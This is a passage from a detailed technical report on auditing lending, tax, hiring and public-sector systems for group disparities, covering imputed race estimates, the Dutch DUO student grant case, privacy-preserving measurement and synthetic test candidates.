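Cov(Y, b) = true gap × Var(b) + E[Cov(Y, b | B)]

Dividing the first line by Var(B) and the second by Var(b) gives

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

regression estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The term E[Cov(Y, B | b)] is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The weighted estimate is then too small, in line with Chen and colleagues' formula. The term E[Cov(Y, b | B)] is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS more often audits those whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black. The regression estimate is then too large. If both terms have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The lower bound is the weighted estimate if both terms are positive and the regression estimate if both are negative.

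The table shows the results of the two estimators for lenders in the 70/30 and 30/70 neighbourhoods, along with the bounds that need no assumptions. All figures are in percentage points.

| Lender | Approval in the two areas | True gap | Weighted | Regression | Bounds without assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group alone (80% of A, 40% of B) | 68%, 52% | 40 | 6.4 | 40 | −44 to 76 |
| Neighbourhood alone | 100%, 0% | 40 | 40 | 250 | 40 to 40 |
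| Favours A within each area | 77%, 23% | 30 | 21.6 | 135 | −6 to 86 |
| Favours B within each area | 73%, 27% | 10 | 18.4 | 115 | −14 to 94 |

At the lender that favours A, the true gap lies between the two estimates, because A's members do better than their neighbours and people in A's main neighbourhood do better than others of their own group. At the lender that favours B, A's members do worse than their neighbours, but people in A's main neighbourhood still do better than others of their own group, so the true gap is smaller than both estimates.

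Both estimates are the same covariance divided by a positive number, so they always have the same sign and the range between them never includes zero. An auditor therefore cannot treat a range that excludes zero as evidence that a gap exists. Any conclusion about the gap's direction is only as reliable as the argument about the two terms.

### How the tax researchers checked the conditions

Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both terms to be positive. Black Americans have lower marriage rates, and unmarried taxpayers may face more audits because of the rules on who can claim a child for the earned income tax credit. Black taxpayers could therefore face different audit rates than other taxpayers with similar names and addresses. Some research also links distinctively Black names to lower incomes, and over part of the income range, people with lower incomes face more audits.

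To test the signs of both terms, Treasury economists matched taxpayers by name and address to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and obtained about 2.5 million matches. Both terms were positive and statistically significant, including after reweighting to resemble the national population. Matches in six other states gave similar results. The gap also changed little when the researchers recalibrated the race probabilities or inferred race from location alone.

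On this evidence, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The weighted estimates of the audit rate are 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, and the regression implies about 1.7% and 0.36%. The 95% confidence interval for the weighted gap is 0.81 to 0.82 percentage points, though it does not account for uncertainty in the race probabilities. Sampling error is therefore much smaller than the difference of about half a point between the two estimates of the gap. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues, by contrast, could not show which group was audited more.

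The conditions did not hold for every group. For people who did not claim the earned income tax credit, the researchers could not establish the sign of the second term. In the North Carolina matches, the true gap for this group was slightly larger than the regression estimate, which was supposed to be the upper bound. The upper bound may also fail for high-income taxpayers and for couples who file jointly and claim the credit. An auditor who reports separate results for subgroups has to repeat the check for each one.

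Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the credit, among whom Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The IRS does not use race to select returns for audit. In simulations, the researchers traced much of the gap to the agency prioritizing overclaimed credits. If it had selected claimants by total underreported tax, Black claimants would have been audited at a lower rate than others.

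### Sensitivity analysis and outside data

Without matched records, an auditor can still ask how wrong the race probabilities would have to be to change the result. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) develops such a sensitivity analysis for algorithms that guide medical decisions. Its case study uses BISG probabilities to assess a tool for osteoporosis treatment. One measure of such a tool is its false negative rate, the share of patients with a condition whom it misses.

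The error in a weighted false negative rate depends on two unknowns. One, ε, is the average error in the group probabilities among the patients the tool missed. The other, ε′, is the average error among those with the condition whom it caught. In a large sample,

weighted rate − true rate = [(1 − w) × m × ε − w × (1 − m) × ε′] / s

Here w is the weighted rate for the group, m is the rate for all patients, and s is the group's share of patients with the condition. The auditor chooses plausible ranges for ε and ε′, calculates the corrected rate at the extremes, and resamples the data to add sampling error. The data rule out some values, since a group's true share of any set of patients must be between 0% and 100%. (The paper describes adding the estimated error to the weighted rate, but under its own definition the correction is a subtraction.)

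The formula also works for approval rates if approved and rejected applicants replace missed and caught patients, and s is the group's share of all applicants. At the lender that approves 80% of A and 40% of B, the average probability of belonging to A is 52.7% among approved applicants, but A's true share of them is 66.7%, so ε is −14 points. Among rejected applicants, the average probability is 46% and A's true share is 25%, so ε′ is +21 points. The formula gives an error of −16.8 points, which is the difference between the weighted rate of 63.2% and the true rate of 80%.

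The auditor would not know these errors. Suppose the auditor is confident that A makes up half of all applicants and guesses that ε is at most 5 points in either direction. Each group's rate could then be off by 6 points, so the gap would be between −5.6 and 18.4 points. The true gap of 40 is far outside that range because the guessed limit on ε was too low.

Reporting the smallest error that would change the verdict is often more useful. The weighted impact ratio for this lender is 0.90. If the probabilities understated A's share of approved applicants by 2.9 points, the ratio would fall to 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. A reader who knows how inaccurate BISG can be would not rely on the 0.90.

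Data from other sources can replace some of the guesswork. In medicine, Wastvedt and colleagues suggest taking s from earlier studies of how common a condition is in each group. A bank that knows the reported race of its mortgage applicants could measure ε among them before choosing a range for its credit cards. Credit card applicants may differ from mortgage applicants, so the mortgage figure should be the starting point for the range rather than its limit.

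### Which assumption to use

The choice depends on what the system or person making the decision could see, and on whether location affects the outcome directly.

- For loans approved by a model that never receives the applicant's name, start with BIRDiE. Weighting is hard to defend, because BISG leaves out the financial data that the model uses. The main threat to BIRDiE is that surnames reflect national origin, so the audit should repeat the estimate with finer surname groups. Regression across all neighbourhoods is unsuitable if local wealth affects approval.
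- For loans where only the directions of the differences seem clear, report the weighted and regression estimates as a range. The bank should first check both directions on its mortgage records, separately for each subgroup in the report.
- For hiring, if software removes names and addresses before anyone scores the application, BIRDiE's assumption is plausible. If the recruiter or tool sees the name, the assumption may fail, and a paired test can check whether the name matters. Weighting is not a safe substitute, because BISG takes no account of other clues on the application, such as schools and languages. In New York City, none of these estimates can appear in the required audit.
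- For prices set by a formula that relies heavily on location, such as car insurance premiums by ZIP code, weighting is reasonable if the race probabilities use the same locations and the formula's other inputs. BIRDiE is also suitable, since it compares people within a place. Regression across places is not. In a 2021 simulation by Pace, which Fisher and colleagues describe, regression was accurate when a fee depended on race but clearly wrong when it depended on neighbourhood income.
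- For prices that a seller negotiates in person, as with the dealer markups in the Ally case, weighting will probably understate the gap because the seller can respond to race directly. BIRDiE is a better choice unless sellers also respond to surnames. It needs outcomes in categories, so the auditor has to divide the prices into bands. McCartan and colleagues did this with tax deductions, using 11 levels.
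- If none of these assumptions is credible, report the bounds that need none. When they include zero, the audit has not established which group does better, and the auditor needs some people's actual group membership to go further.

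## Collecting self-reported data for some users

Knowing the actual group of even some users lets an auditor test the assumptions behind an imputed estimate, or do without imputation. A deployer's main ways to get this information, in rough order of effort, are to add an optional question, survey a random sample, match its records to a register that holds the attribute, and ask a statistics office for group totals. The law rules out some of these in some fields.

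### An optional question and the people who skip it

Few people may answer an optional question. LinkedIn invites members to state their race or ethnicity in a "Self-ID" survey and, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, has answers from about 6% of its US members. LinkedIn concluded that results from this group do not generalise, because different types of members answer or decline for different reasons. It considered a statistical correction but did not think the corrected figures would be reliable enough to act on.

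Even with a much higher response rate, an audit can be inconclusive. Suppose 600 of an employer's 1,000 applicants state their sex. Among those 600, the employer selected 150 of the 300 men and 126 of the 300 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. It also selected 200 of the 400 applicants who did not answer. The table shows the result for all 1,000 applicants if half of those 400 are men and half are women.

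| Selected among the 400 who did not answer | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 men, no women | 70.0% | 25.2% | 0.36 |
| 120 men, 80 women | 54.0% | 41.2% | 0.76 |
| 80 men, 120 women | 46.0% | 49.2% | 1.07 |
| No men, 200 women | 30.0% | 65.2% | 2.17 |

With 120 men and 80 women, the employer fails the four-fifths rule. With 80 men and 120 women, it selects women more often than men. The top and bottom rows show the limits of what is possible, even if the auditor does not assume that the 400 are half men and half women.

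An audit that reports only the 0.84 hides all of this. It should also state how many people did not answer and how many of them the employer selected. Here the employer selected 50% of them, compared with 46% of those who answered, so the two sets of applicants differ in at least one respect. The audit should then give the range and the point at which the verdict changes, for example:

Among the 600 applicants who stated their sex, the impact ratio for women (their selection rate divided by men's) is 0.84. For all 1,000 applicants, it could be anywhere from 0.36 to 2.17, depending on the sex of the other 400. If half of those 400 are women, the overall ratio is at least 0.8 only if women make up at least 86 of the 200 selected from that group.

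Women are 46% of the selected applicants who stated their sex, and 86 of 200 is 43%, so a small difference between the two sets would be enough to change the verdict.

### Surveying a random sample

A deployer can also choose users at random and ask them directly. Some will still not answer, but with a small sample the deployer can afford reminders, phone calls or payments. The employer in the example could pick 100 of its 400 non-respondents at random and follow up only with them. If it reached them all and found 50 men, 30 of whom it had selected, and 50 women, 20 of whom it had selected, it could multiply these figures by four. That gives the second row of the table and a ratio of 0.76. Asking before making the decisions is better, because rejected applicants have less reason to reply.

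The required sample size depends on how precisely the auditor needs to know the gap. If two groups have selection rates p and q and n people from each answer, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about

1.96 × √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n]

With 300 people in each of two groups and rates of 50% and 42%, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about 8 points, as large as the gap itself. A margin of 3 points requires 1.96² × 0.4936 / 0.03², or about 2,100 people in each group. If a third of those invited reply, the deployer has to invite about 12,600 people in total.

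If a group makes up 10% of users, a simple random sample needs about 11,600 answers to get the same 3-point margin for that group, since only about 1,160 of them will come from it. The deployer can reduce the number of answers needed by using BISG probabilities to invite more people who are likely to belong to the group, then weighting the answers to correct for the oversampling. These margins don't account for bias from non-response, which a larger sample does not reduce.

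### Linking records to a register

Some public registers record the attribute, such as the voter records that the tax researchers used to check their estimates. Matching users to a register avoids having to ask them, but voter files omit non-citizens and anyone who has not registered, and a match on address will miss many people who have recently moved.

Some matches will also be wrong. If 5% of the records are matched to the wrong person at random, a 10-point gap between groups appears as 9.5 points. This error is much smaller than the errors from imputation, so the main concern is usually which users are missing from the matched data.

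A register may also define groups differently from how the people in it would. Dutch population statistics record where people and their parents were born, not how they describe themselves. Someone whose grandparents emigrated from Morocco counts as being of Dutch origin if both parents were born in the Netherlands, but an official who sees the person's surname may still treat them as Moroccan.

### Group totals from a statistics office: the Dutch student grants

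A national statistics office can do the matching itself and give the auditor only totals. This is how auditors measured discrimination by DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants.

Between 2012 and 2023, DUO checked whether students who received the grant for living away from home really did. A simple rule gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' address, but not on origin. Staff then used the scores and their work instructions to choose whom to visit at home.

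The first evidence of a disparity came from lawyers who had defended students against DUO. Journalists approached 70 of them, and 32 shared information, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). Those 32 said the student had a migrant background in 367 of their 376 court cases (98%). The other 38 lawyers might have reported a lower share, and students who go to court may differ from all those DUO checked.

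The consultancy PwC then examined the process for the education ministry. It had no data on the students' own origin, so it used migration statistics by postcode. From these, it could not establish with certainty that DUO had treated similar cases equally, but it concluded that the selection process as a whole had discriminated indirectly. The government apologised for this on 1 March 2024. Two months later, Statistics Netherlands supplied figures on origin, which Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) contrasts with earlier work based on surnames and assessments.

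*Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, describes how DUO sent its records to Statistics Netherlands, which returned counts by origin for 1,401 groups of students, such as those in one age band and one type of education. Statistics Netherlands rounded the counts to the nearest ten and published nothing on groups of fewer than ten, so the auditors never learned any individual's origin.

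In 2014, 22% of the 248,650 students with the grant had a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent were born outside Europe. They made up 36% of the students the rule scored as high risk and 63% of the 2,810 whom staff selected for a check. DUO checked about 3.2% of students with this background, compared with 0.5% of students of Dutch origin, a ratio of 6.2. These figures have no sampling error because they cover every student.

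The counts also show that the disparity arose in two steps. The rule was twice as likely to score a student with a non-European background as high risk, and staff were then 5.5 times as likely to select such a student from the high-risk group. The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but the work instructions may have contributed to the disparity, for instance by excluding student housing from visits.

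Of the students DUO found breaking the rules in 2014, 86% had a non-European background, but DUO had checked far more of these students. The group totals therefore could not show whether they broke the rules more often. Only a random sample could show that, and the samples DUO had drawn were too small.

The figures for 2019 show why an auditor should check who is in an "unknown" category before dropping it. DUO's rule could not assess 11,260 of about 50,000 students because it lacked their parents' address. About 71% of these students had a non-European background, and they were often refugees or other migrants whose parents were not in the Dutch records. DUO gave the unassessed students low priority for checks. Based on the published counts, the rule scored 29% of all students with a non-European background as high risk, and 30% of everyone else. Among students it could assess, the shares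 were 48% and 34%, so the rule looks biased only when the auditor leaves out the unknowns. The audit should report both comparisons and explain what happened to the unknowns.

An auditor also has to decide in advance which tables to request. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to choose them without any demographic data. The software repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for clusters that the system flags unusually often. In the 2014 data, it found a cluster of 35,042 students, mostly in vocational education and living near their parents. The rule had scored 50% of them as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two clusters. According to the Statistics Netherlands tables, about 41% of students in the first cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17%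 and 10% in the others.

The clusters alone cannot establish discrimination, as Holstege and colleagues point out, but they can suggest which characteristics to ask a statistics office about. The method would also miss a system that treats people differently by origin within every cluster.

The government announced €61 million in compensation in 2024. In June 2026, a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the authorities to stop this kind of data-driven profiling, according to *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* in Advalvas.

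### Combining a labelled sample with BISG

An auditor can also use the answers of a few people to check an estimate that covers everyone. In the tax study, the true gap lay between the weighted estimate and the regression estimate as long as two average covariances had the same sign. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, extended this result to other measures, such as differences in false positive rates, and checked the signs on a small labelled subset of the data. The method has four steps:

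1. Estimate everyone's probability of belonging to the group, for instance with BISG.
2. Among labelled people with similar probabilities, measure whether members of the group get the outcome more often than others.
3. Among labelled people of the same group, measure whether those with higher probabilities get the outcome more often.
4. If both relationships have the same sign, calculate the weighted and regression estimates for the whole population. The true gap lies between them, apart from sampling error.

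The proof also requires that the probabilities are calibrated and that the labelled people come from the same population as everyone else. The 6% of LinkedIn members who chose to answer would not meet the second condition.

The researchers tested the method on voter files from six Southern states where voters report their race. They trained a model to predict who voted in 2016 and measured the gaps in its predictions and error rates between Black and other voters. They used 150,000 voters in each state and gave the method the true race of 1,500. The bounds contained the true gap every time, within sampling error, and nearly always showed which group had the higher rate. On average, they were 3.8 times narrower than the assumption-free bounds of Kallus and colleagues, which ran from about −50 to +50 points. In the published version, Elzayn and colleagues also tested the method on criminal-risk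 data for 1,226 defendants, half of them labelled, and the bounds were 1.7 times narrower on average.

Bounds that use the self-reported labels can easily beat assumption-free bounds, which use no labels. A harder test is to compare them with an estimate from the 1,500 labelled people alone. If those people are a random sample and a quarter of them belong to the group, that estimate of the gap is unbiased, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points. The bounds are worth using only if they are narrower than that interval.

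The labelled sample also has to be large enough to get the signs right. The lender described earlier approves 55% of A and 45% of B but favours B by 10 points within each neighbourhood. The true gap between the groups' approval rates, 10 points, lies outside the range between the two estimates, 18.4 and 115. With 1,500 labels, an auditor can measure B's advantage within neighbourhoods to within about 4.6 points, and so would see that the signs differ and the bounds do not apply. With 150 labels, the margin is about 15 points, and the auditor could easily get the sign wrong.

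The labels can still be useful when the signs differ. The error in the weighted estimate depends only on how A fares compared with its neighbours. The auditor can estimate this error from the labels (here 8.4 points) and subtract it from the weighted estimate of 18.4 to get a corrected gap of 10. With 1,500 labels, the corrected gap has a margin of error of about 3.9 points, compared with 5.0 for a direct comparison of the labelled members of A and B. The gain is small because neighbourhood predicts group poorly in this example, and it would be larger with surnames.

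### Measuring without revealing anyone's race

People who are willing to state their race for an audit may not want the company's product teams to see it. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* describes how LinkedIn divides the data between two teams. The testing team holds members' survey answers and BISG probabilities. The product team holds the results of the system under test, such as whether a model misclassified each member. They combine the data as follows:

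1. The testing team randomly changes 5.26% of the survey answers to another of the six racial groups, so that nobody can be sure any one answer is real. It then uses the altered answers for members who responded and BISG probabilities for the rest.
2. It lowers any very high probability to below a limit, by default 82.5%, and spreads the difference over the other groups. This hides which members answered the survey.
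3. Each team encrypts the member numbers with its own key, then encrypts the other team's encrypted numbers. The order of encryption does not matter, so the same member ends up with the same code in both files, and the teams can match records without seeing whose they are.
4. The product team also encrypts its results in a form that allows addition. The testing team computes the weighted totals for each racial group without being able to read the results.
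5. The product team decrypts only those totals.

LinkedIn keeps the totals and deletes the individual records. It requires a minimum number of people per measurement. It also prohibits repeating a measurement with only a few records changed, because comparing the two results could reveal the data in those records. Members can opt out.

The noise makes small groups harder to measure. Suppose the true selection rate is 42% in one group and 50% in every other. If the group makes up 10% of respondents, about 9% of the people recorded in it after step 1 will belong to other groups, and the 8-point gap will appear to be 7.2 points. If it makes up 1%, more than half of the people recorded in it will belong to other groups, and the gap will appear to be 3.8 points.

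An auditor who knows the rate of changed answers can correct for this, but the margin of error becomes about 8% wider for the larger group and 50% wider for the smaller one. LinkedIn left the correction to future work. Step 2 can matter more. In a simplified case with two equal groups whose members all answered truthfully, counting each person as 82.5% of their own group and 17.5% of the other would shrink an 8-point gap to 5.2 points.

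In a demonstration without the encrypted computation, the researchers estimated that 23.3% of White members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles. An earlier LinkedIn analysis based only on survey answers gave 34.6% and 33.4%. The two samples are not directly comparable, but the survey figures are about 11 points higher, as one would expect if senior members were more likely to answer.

Other companies use an outside partner. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, announced in 2020, measures whether hosts accept guests at different rates depending on the race a guest appears to be, which a research partner judges from data that Airbnb has anonymised. Meta agreed to measure and reduce racial disparities in ad delivery as part of a 2022 settlement with the US housing department. It uses BISG with added noise, and Elzayn and colleagues report that it also began working with the polling company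 YouGov to ask users their race outside Meta's platforms. Meta combines the encrypted answers through a joint computation with outside parties.

### Objections to collecting the data

People may not trust the organisation that asks for their demographic data. If those who expect unfair treatment are the least likely to answer, the audit will have the least data on the groups it most needs to cover. Asking through an independent body such as a pollster may help, and a statistics office can avoid asking altogether. Neither measure makes non-response harmless, so an audit has to report it, including people who opt out.

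Another fear is that someone could use a file listing people's race to discriminate. LinkedIn rejected two earlier designs partly for this reason. One would have copied all the data to an isolated store, and the other would have kept the randomly altered answers, leaving false labels attached to some members. Its final system reduces the risk inside the company, but members still have to trust LinkedIn to run it as described. Not collecting the data doesn't prevent disparities, however. In the Dutch case, DUO's rule never used origin, yet the disparity went unnoticed for more than ten years.

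Deployers also worry that measuring a disparity creates evidence against them. A disparity may still come to light if the organisation does not measure it, as DUO's did when journalists surveyed a few dozen lawyers. This is less likely for a lender or an employer whose rejected applicants rarely go to court and cannot compare their results. Such a deployer may well be legally safer if it does not measure, unless a regulator requires it to.

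## Building synthetic test candidates

An auditor who can neither infer nor ask for the demographic attributes of real applicants can test the system on synthetic candidates instead. For a tool that nobody has used yet, there may be no other population to test. The work has five steps:

1. Define the job and the applicant pool, including which qualifications and career histories occur in it and how often.
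2. Write the profiles.
3. Assign each profile to a group, usually with a group signal that the system can see.
4. Run the system with the settings it has in actual use.
5. Calculate selection rates and impact ratios, with a measure of uncertainty.

### Identical groups or realistic groups

The auditor's most important choice is whether to give every group the same distribution of qualifications or to reproduce the differences in the real pool. Suppose a screening tool ignores sex and selects 50% of candidates without a career gap and 10% of those with one. Among real applicants, 10% of men and 40% of women have a gap. The tool selects 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46% of men and 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34% of women. The impact ratio is 0.74, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the auditor instead gives a career gap to 25% of the synthetic men and 25% of the synthetic women, the tool selects 40% of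 each, and the ratio is 1.0.

Both audits are computed correctly. The first shows that the tool would select women much less often than men from a pool like the employer's, because of how it treats gaps. The second shows that the tool treats men and women with the same history alike. Only the first addresses whether women do as well as men, so an employer that publishes the 1.0 from the second as evidence that they do is misusing it.

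The realistic version is only as good as its assumptions about the pool:

| Men with a gap | Women with a gap | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 46% | 34% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 33% | 46% | 36.8% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 20% | 46% | 42% | 0.91 |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |

An auditor who puts the share of women with a gap at 33% instead of 40% would pass the tool. The employer's files may not reveal the true share. If they show only that 25% of all applicants have a gap and that half the applicants are women, that share could be anything from 0% to 50%, and the ratio anything from 1.67 to 0.60. Labour surveys can narrow the range, but they describe workers in general, not the people who apply for this job.

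Making the groups identical also involves a judgement, because it treats every equalised feature as a legitimate reason to reject someone. In a disparate-impact case, an employer would have to prove that a career gap is such a reason. A compromise is to give both groups the same skills but let features of doubtful relevance, such as gaps, vary as they do among real applicants. The tool in the example would then score 0.74, and the employer would have to defend its treatment of gaps.

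Running both populations through the same tool helps separate the causes of a disparity. Suppose another tool treats men as before but selects 40% of women without a gap and 8% of those with one. In the realistic population, it selects 27.2% of women and 46% of men, a disparity of 18.8 percentage points. If 10% of each group has a gap, it selects 36.8% of women and the disparity falls to 9.2 points. Those 9.2 points come from the tool's response to sex, and the other 9.6 come from the difference in gap rates. If 40% of each group has a gap, the split is 6.8 and 12 points, so the audit should state which gap rate it used for both groups.

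### Writing the profiles

The simplest profiles come from templates. OECD's *FairNow*, a catalogue entry on one auditing firm's method, describes résumés for a wide range of jobs and seniority levels. The firm adds details that link each résumé to a race and gender and keeps everything relevant to the job identical, so any difference in scores must come from the added details. According to the entry, such résumés may lack the variety of real applications and may lag behind changes in who applies.

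Other researchers base their candidates on real careers. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses about 3,000 candidates from a dataset based on anonymised résumés, with realistic sequences of jobs and months spent in each. The paper adds each job's tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. An auditor can also replace one part of a real CV, which keeps the rest authentic but requires access to people's CVs.

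The most elaborate version is in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025). The researchers asked people in Europe to donate anonymous CVs and to state their age, gender, religion, origin and any disability. They received 1,211 CVs and used 948. For each synthetic CV, their program takes a job sector, a length of experience and a demographic attribute, and finds matching donated CVs. It then estimates how many entries such a CV usually has, and fills it with degrees and jobs drawn from those CVs in date order. Employers and universities come from a shuffled list, so that no synthetic CV reproduces a donor's. A research assistant rated the 2,218 synthetic CVs for plausibility and kept 1,730.

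The privacy rules limited what the program could produce because it needed more than 20 real CVs for any combination of characteristics. Each synthetic CV therefore represents only one demographic attribute, so none represents, for example, a woman over 50. There are also no profiles of disabled people or Muslims, and none from construction, transport or personal services. The assistant also excluded possible but unusual careers, such as a chief executive who later becomes an accounting assistant. That makes the CVs more believable, but tests using them would miss a tool's penalty for unusual careers.

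These CVs contain no names, so a hiring tool can respond only to differences in the careers, and a tool that marks down women's names could pass a test on them. FairNow's résumés differ only in the demographic signals, so a test on them would not catch a tool that marks down career gaps.

The researchers checked that the synthetic set resembled the donated one in its shares of women, age groups and sectors. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the difference was 0.01 for gender, 0.14 for age and 0.22 for years of experience. An auditor of the tool in the example would instead need to check whether women have gaps as often in the synthetic set as in the real one. Two sets can match on gender and on gaps separately and still differ in how often women have gaps. The program picks jobs partly at random, so some of the gaps in its CVs are probably accidental.

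Profiles written by a language model are the cheapest to produce, but they can introduce unintended differences between groups. *Bias audits for AI in employment*, by Upwage, which sells an AI interviewer, describes asking a model for candidates from different groups who were equally suited to a job. The model gave a Hispanic man a high-school equivalency certificate and a fast-food job, and a White woman an art history degree and a research job. Research that Upwage cites found that generated résumés for women listed about 16 fewer months of experience than those for men. A test on such profiles mixes the audited tool's behaviour with the model's stereotypes, and the candidates are neither identical across groups nor realistic.

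Upwage wrote each candidate's education and work history first, at five levels of fit for the job, and then attached one of 16 combinations of race and gender. The Hispanic man and the White woman therefore had the same diploma and the same construction jobs. An auditor who wants realistic groups can work in the same order, but should use data on real applicants to set how often each history appears instead of leaving it to the model.

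The auditor must also make sure that the system can detect each candidate's group. If the group appears only in the auditor's spreadsheet and the histories are identical, then no matter how the tool treats women, the ratio will be 1.0, apart from chance variation. Most audits use names as the signal, and the choice of names affects the result.

### Running the test and computing the ratios

The synthetic candidates should reach the system in the same form as real ones, with the same file types, job description and cut-off. Employers can adjust these tools, so a test on one configuration may not apply to another. Customers of the hiring-software company Eightfold, for instance, can edit its AI interviewer's questions and scoring criteria. In New York City, audits of scoring tools count the candidates who score above the sample median, but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out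 in *Auditing the Audits* that employers in practice set their own cut-offs. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, the auditor should also calculate the impact ratio at that cut-off.

With real applicants the sample is whatever the employer has, but the auditor can make a synthetic sample as large as needed. For selection rates p and q in two groups of n candidates each, a 95% interval for the impact ratio p/q runs from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

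k = exp(1.96 × √[(1 − p)/(np) + (1 − q)/(nq)])

With 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the career-gap example, the ratio of 0.74 has an interval of 0.66 to 0.82, which includes the four-fifths threshold. With 10,000 of each, the interval is 0.71 to 0.77. These intervals account only for sampling error. If the auditor was wrong about how many women have career gaps, adding candidates would narrow the interval without correcting the ratio.

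The formula also assumes that the candidates are independent. If the auditor makes 1,000 candidates by varying 12 basic profiles, candidates that share a profile are not independent, so the auditor should calculate the interval by resampling the basic profiles. Tools built on language models can give the same CV different scores on different days, so the auditor should score each candidate several times and average the scores.

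### What published audits disclosed

Most of the public examples come from New York City's hiring law, which lets auditors use test data when historical data are insufficient. The term "test data" covers more than invented people. In DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' group, listed pilot studies, validation studies and simulated data as possible sources and asked whether the city would set parameters for them, which it did not do.

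Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 audit reports published between July 2023 and November 2024. About 16% used test data and 75% used historical data; the source was unclear in the rest. One audit's test data were scores from a random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to group, so every ratio would be close to 1 in a large enough sample, however the tool treated real candidates.

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) reports that every selection rate and every ratio was 1.000. The audited tool, made by the testing company HackerRank, checks webcam pictures taken during an online test and flags a candidate if, for example, 90% of the pictures show no face. HackerRank lacked candidates' self-declared attributes, so it used FairFace, a public set of Flickr photographs labelled by race and gender. Photographs collected to show faces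 are an easy test for software that looks for a face, and they may reveal little about how it performs with a cheap webcam in a dim room. HackerRank described sampling 100 images per category, but the table of results covers 28,000 images, or 2,000 for each combination of race and gender. The auditor noted the limits of the data and passed the system.

A second HackerRank tool checks coding tests for plagiarism. Its audit used real candidates, but HackerRank inferred their race and gender from their names. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) argues that inferred labels probably make the records "Test Data" under the city's rules, subject to the department's discretion. Yet the department's guidance says that an audit may not use inferred data, so this reading would allow as test data what the guidance prohibits. The tool left 86.0%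 of Hispanic candidates and 76.2% of Black candidates unflagged. The published ratio between these rates is 0.866, but the rates as reported give 0.886.

The most detailed recent disclosure is Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026). Eightfold had real interviews with self-reported gender but too little data on race, so it instructed a language model to play candidates, using 12 personas and names generated for each racial group, with 238 interviews per group. The share who scored at or above the median ranged from 65.1% for Native American candidates (155 of 238) to 67.6% for Black candidates (161 of 238), so the lowest impact ratio was 0.963. Treating the interviews as independent gives an uncertainty interval of about 0.85 to 1.09 for that ratio.

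Because the groups differed in their names and drew on only a dozen personas, the test mainly shows that the system responded little, if at all, to the names. Real Native American applicants may differ from others in schooling, work history or manner of speaking, and the test could not detect a disparity caused by those differences. It also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of names, because the model's answers may have varied by group too if it had the candidate's name when it answered the questions. Eightfold labels the race results as synthetic in its table and describes on its page how it made them, which is more than many of the earlier reports did.

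### How generated CVs differ from real ones

Readers cannot easily tell a good synthetic CV from a real one. Saldivar and colleagues showed 1,000 CVs, half of them synthetic, to 300 online workers, who identified 53% correctly. About three workers read each CV. Of the 500 synthetic CVs, 442 were judged real by at least one reader and 260 by at least two. If three readers had guessed at random, those counts would have been about 438 and 250.

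A hiring tool may respond to differences between synthetic and real résumés that people miss. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) uses 525 résumés that a language model wrote from real examples, along with 1,175 real ones from a public collection. The real résumés are less structured and cover more fields, such as construction and fitness. A tool that relies on tidy headings would therefore process the generated résumés more easily.

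The difference can also change scores. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) takes 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were in wide use, replaces the opening summary with one written by a model, and leaves the experience, skills and education unchanged. The study found that models acting as recruiters favoured text they had written. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) concludes that the model that writes the test résumés should come from a different family from the one that scores them. The candidates in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) need particular care because Google's Gemini models wrote both the profiles and the labels of who suits which job.

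A tool's preference for generated text can change an audit's result even when both groups benefit from it. Suppose polished CVs raise the selection rates in the career-gap example to 95% for candidates without a gap and 75% for those with one. With the same realistic shares of gaps, the tool now selects 93% of men and 87% of women. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates rises from 0.74 to 0.94, so the tool passes, although it rejects women nearly twice as often as men.

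An auditor can check whether synthetic candidates are realistic without knowing anyone's race or sex, by comparing the tool's scores for them with its scores for recent real applicants. If the tool selects 40% of real applicants and 90% of synthetic ones, the synthetic ones are too strong or too polished. Similar scores do not prove that the test is realistic, since two pools can have the same average for different reasons.

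### When to use synthetic candidates

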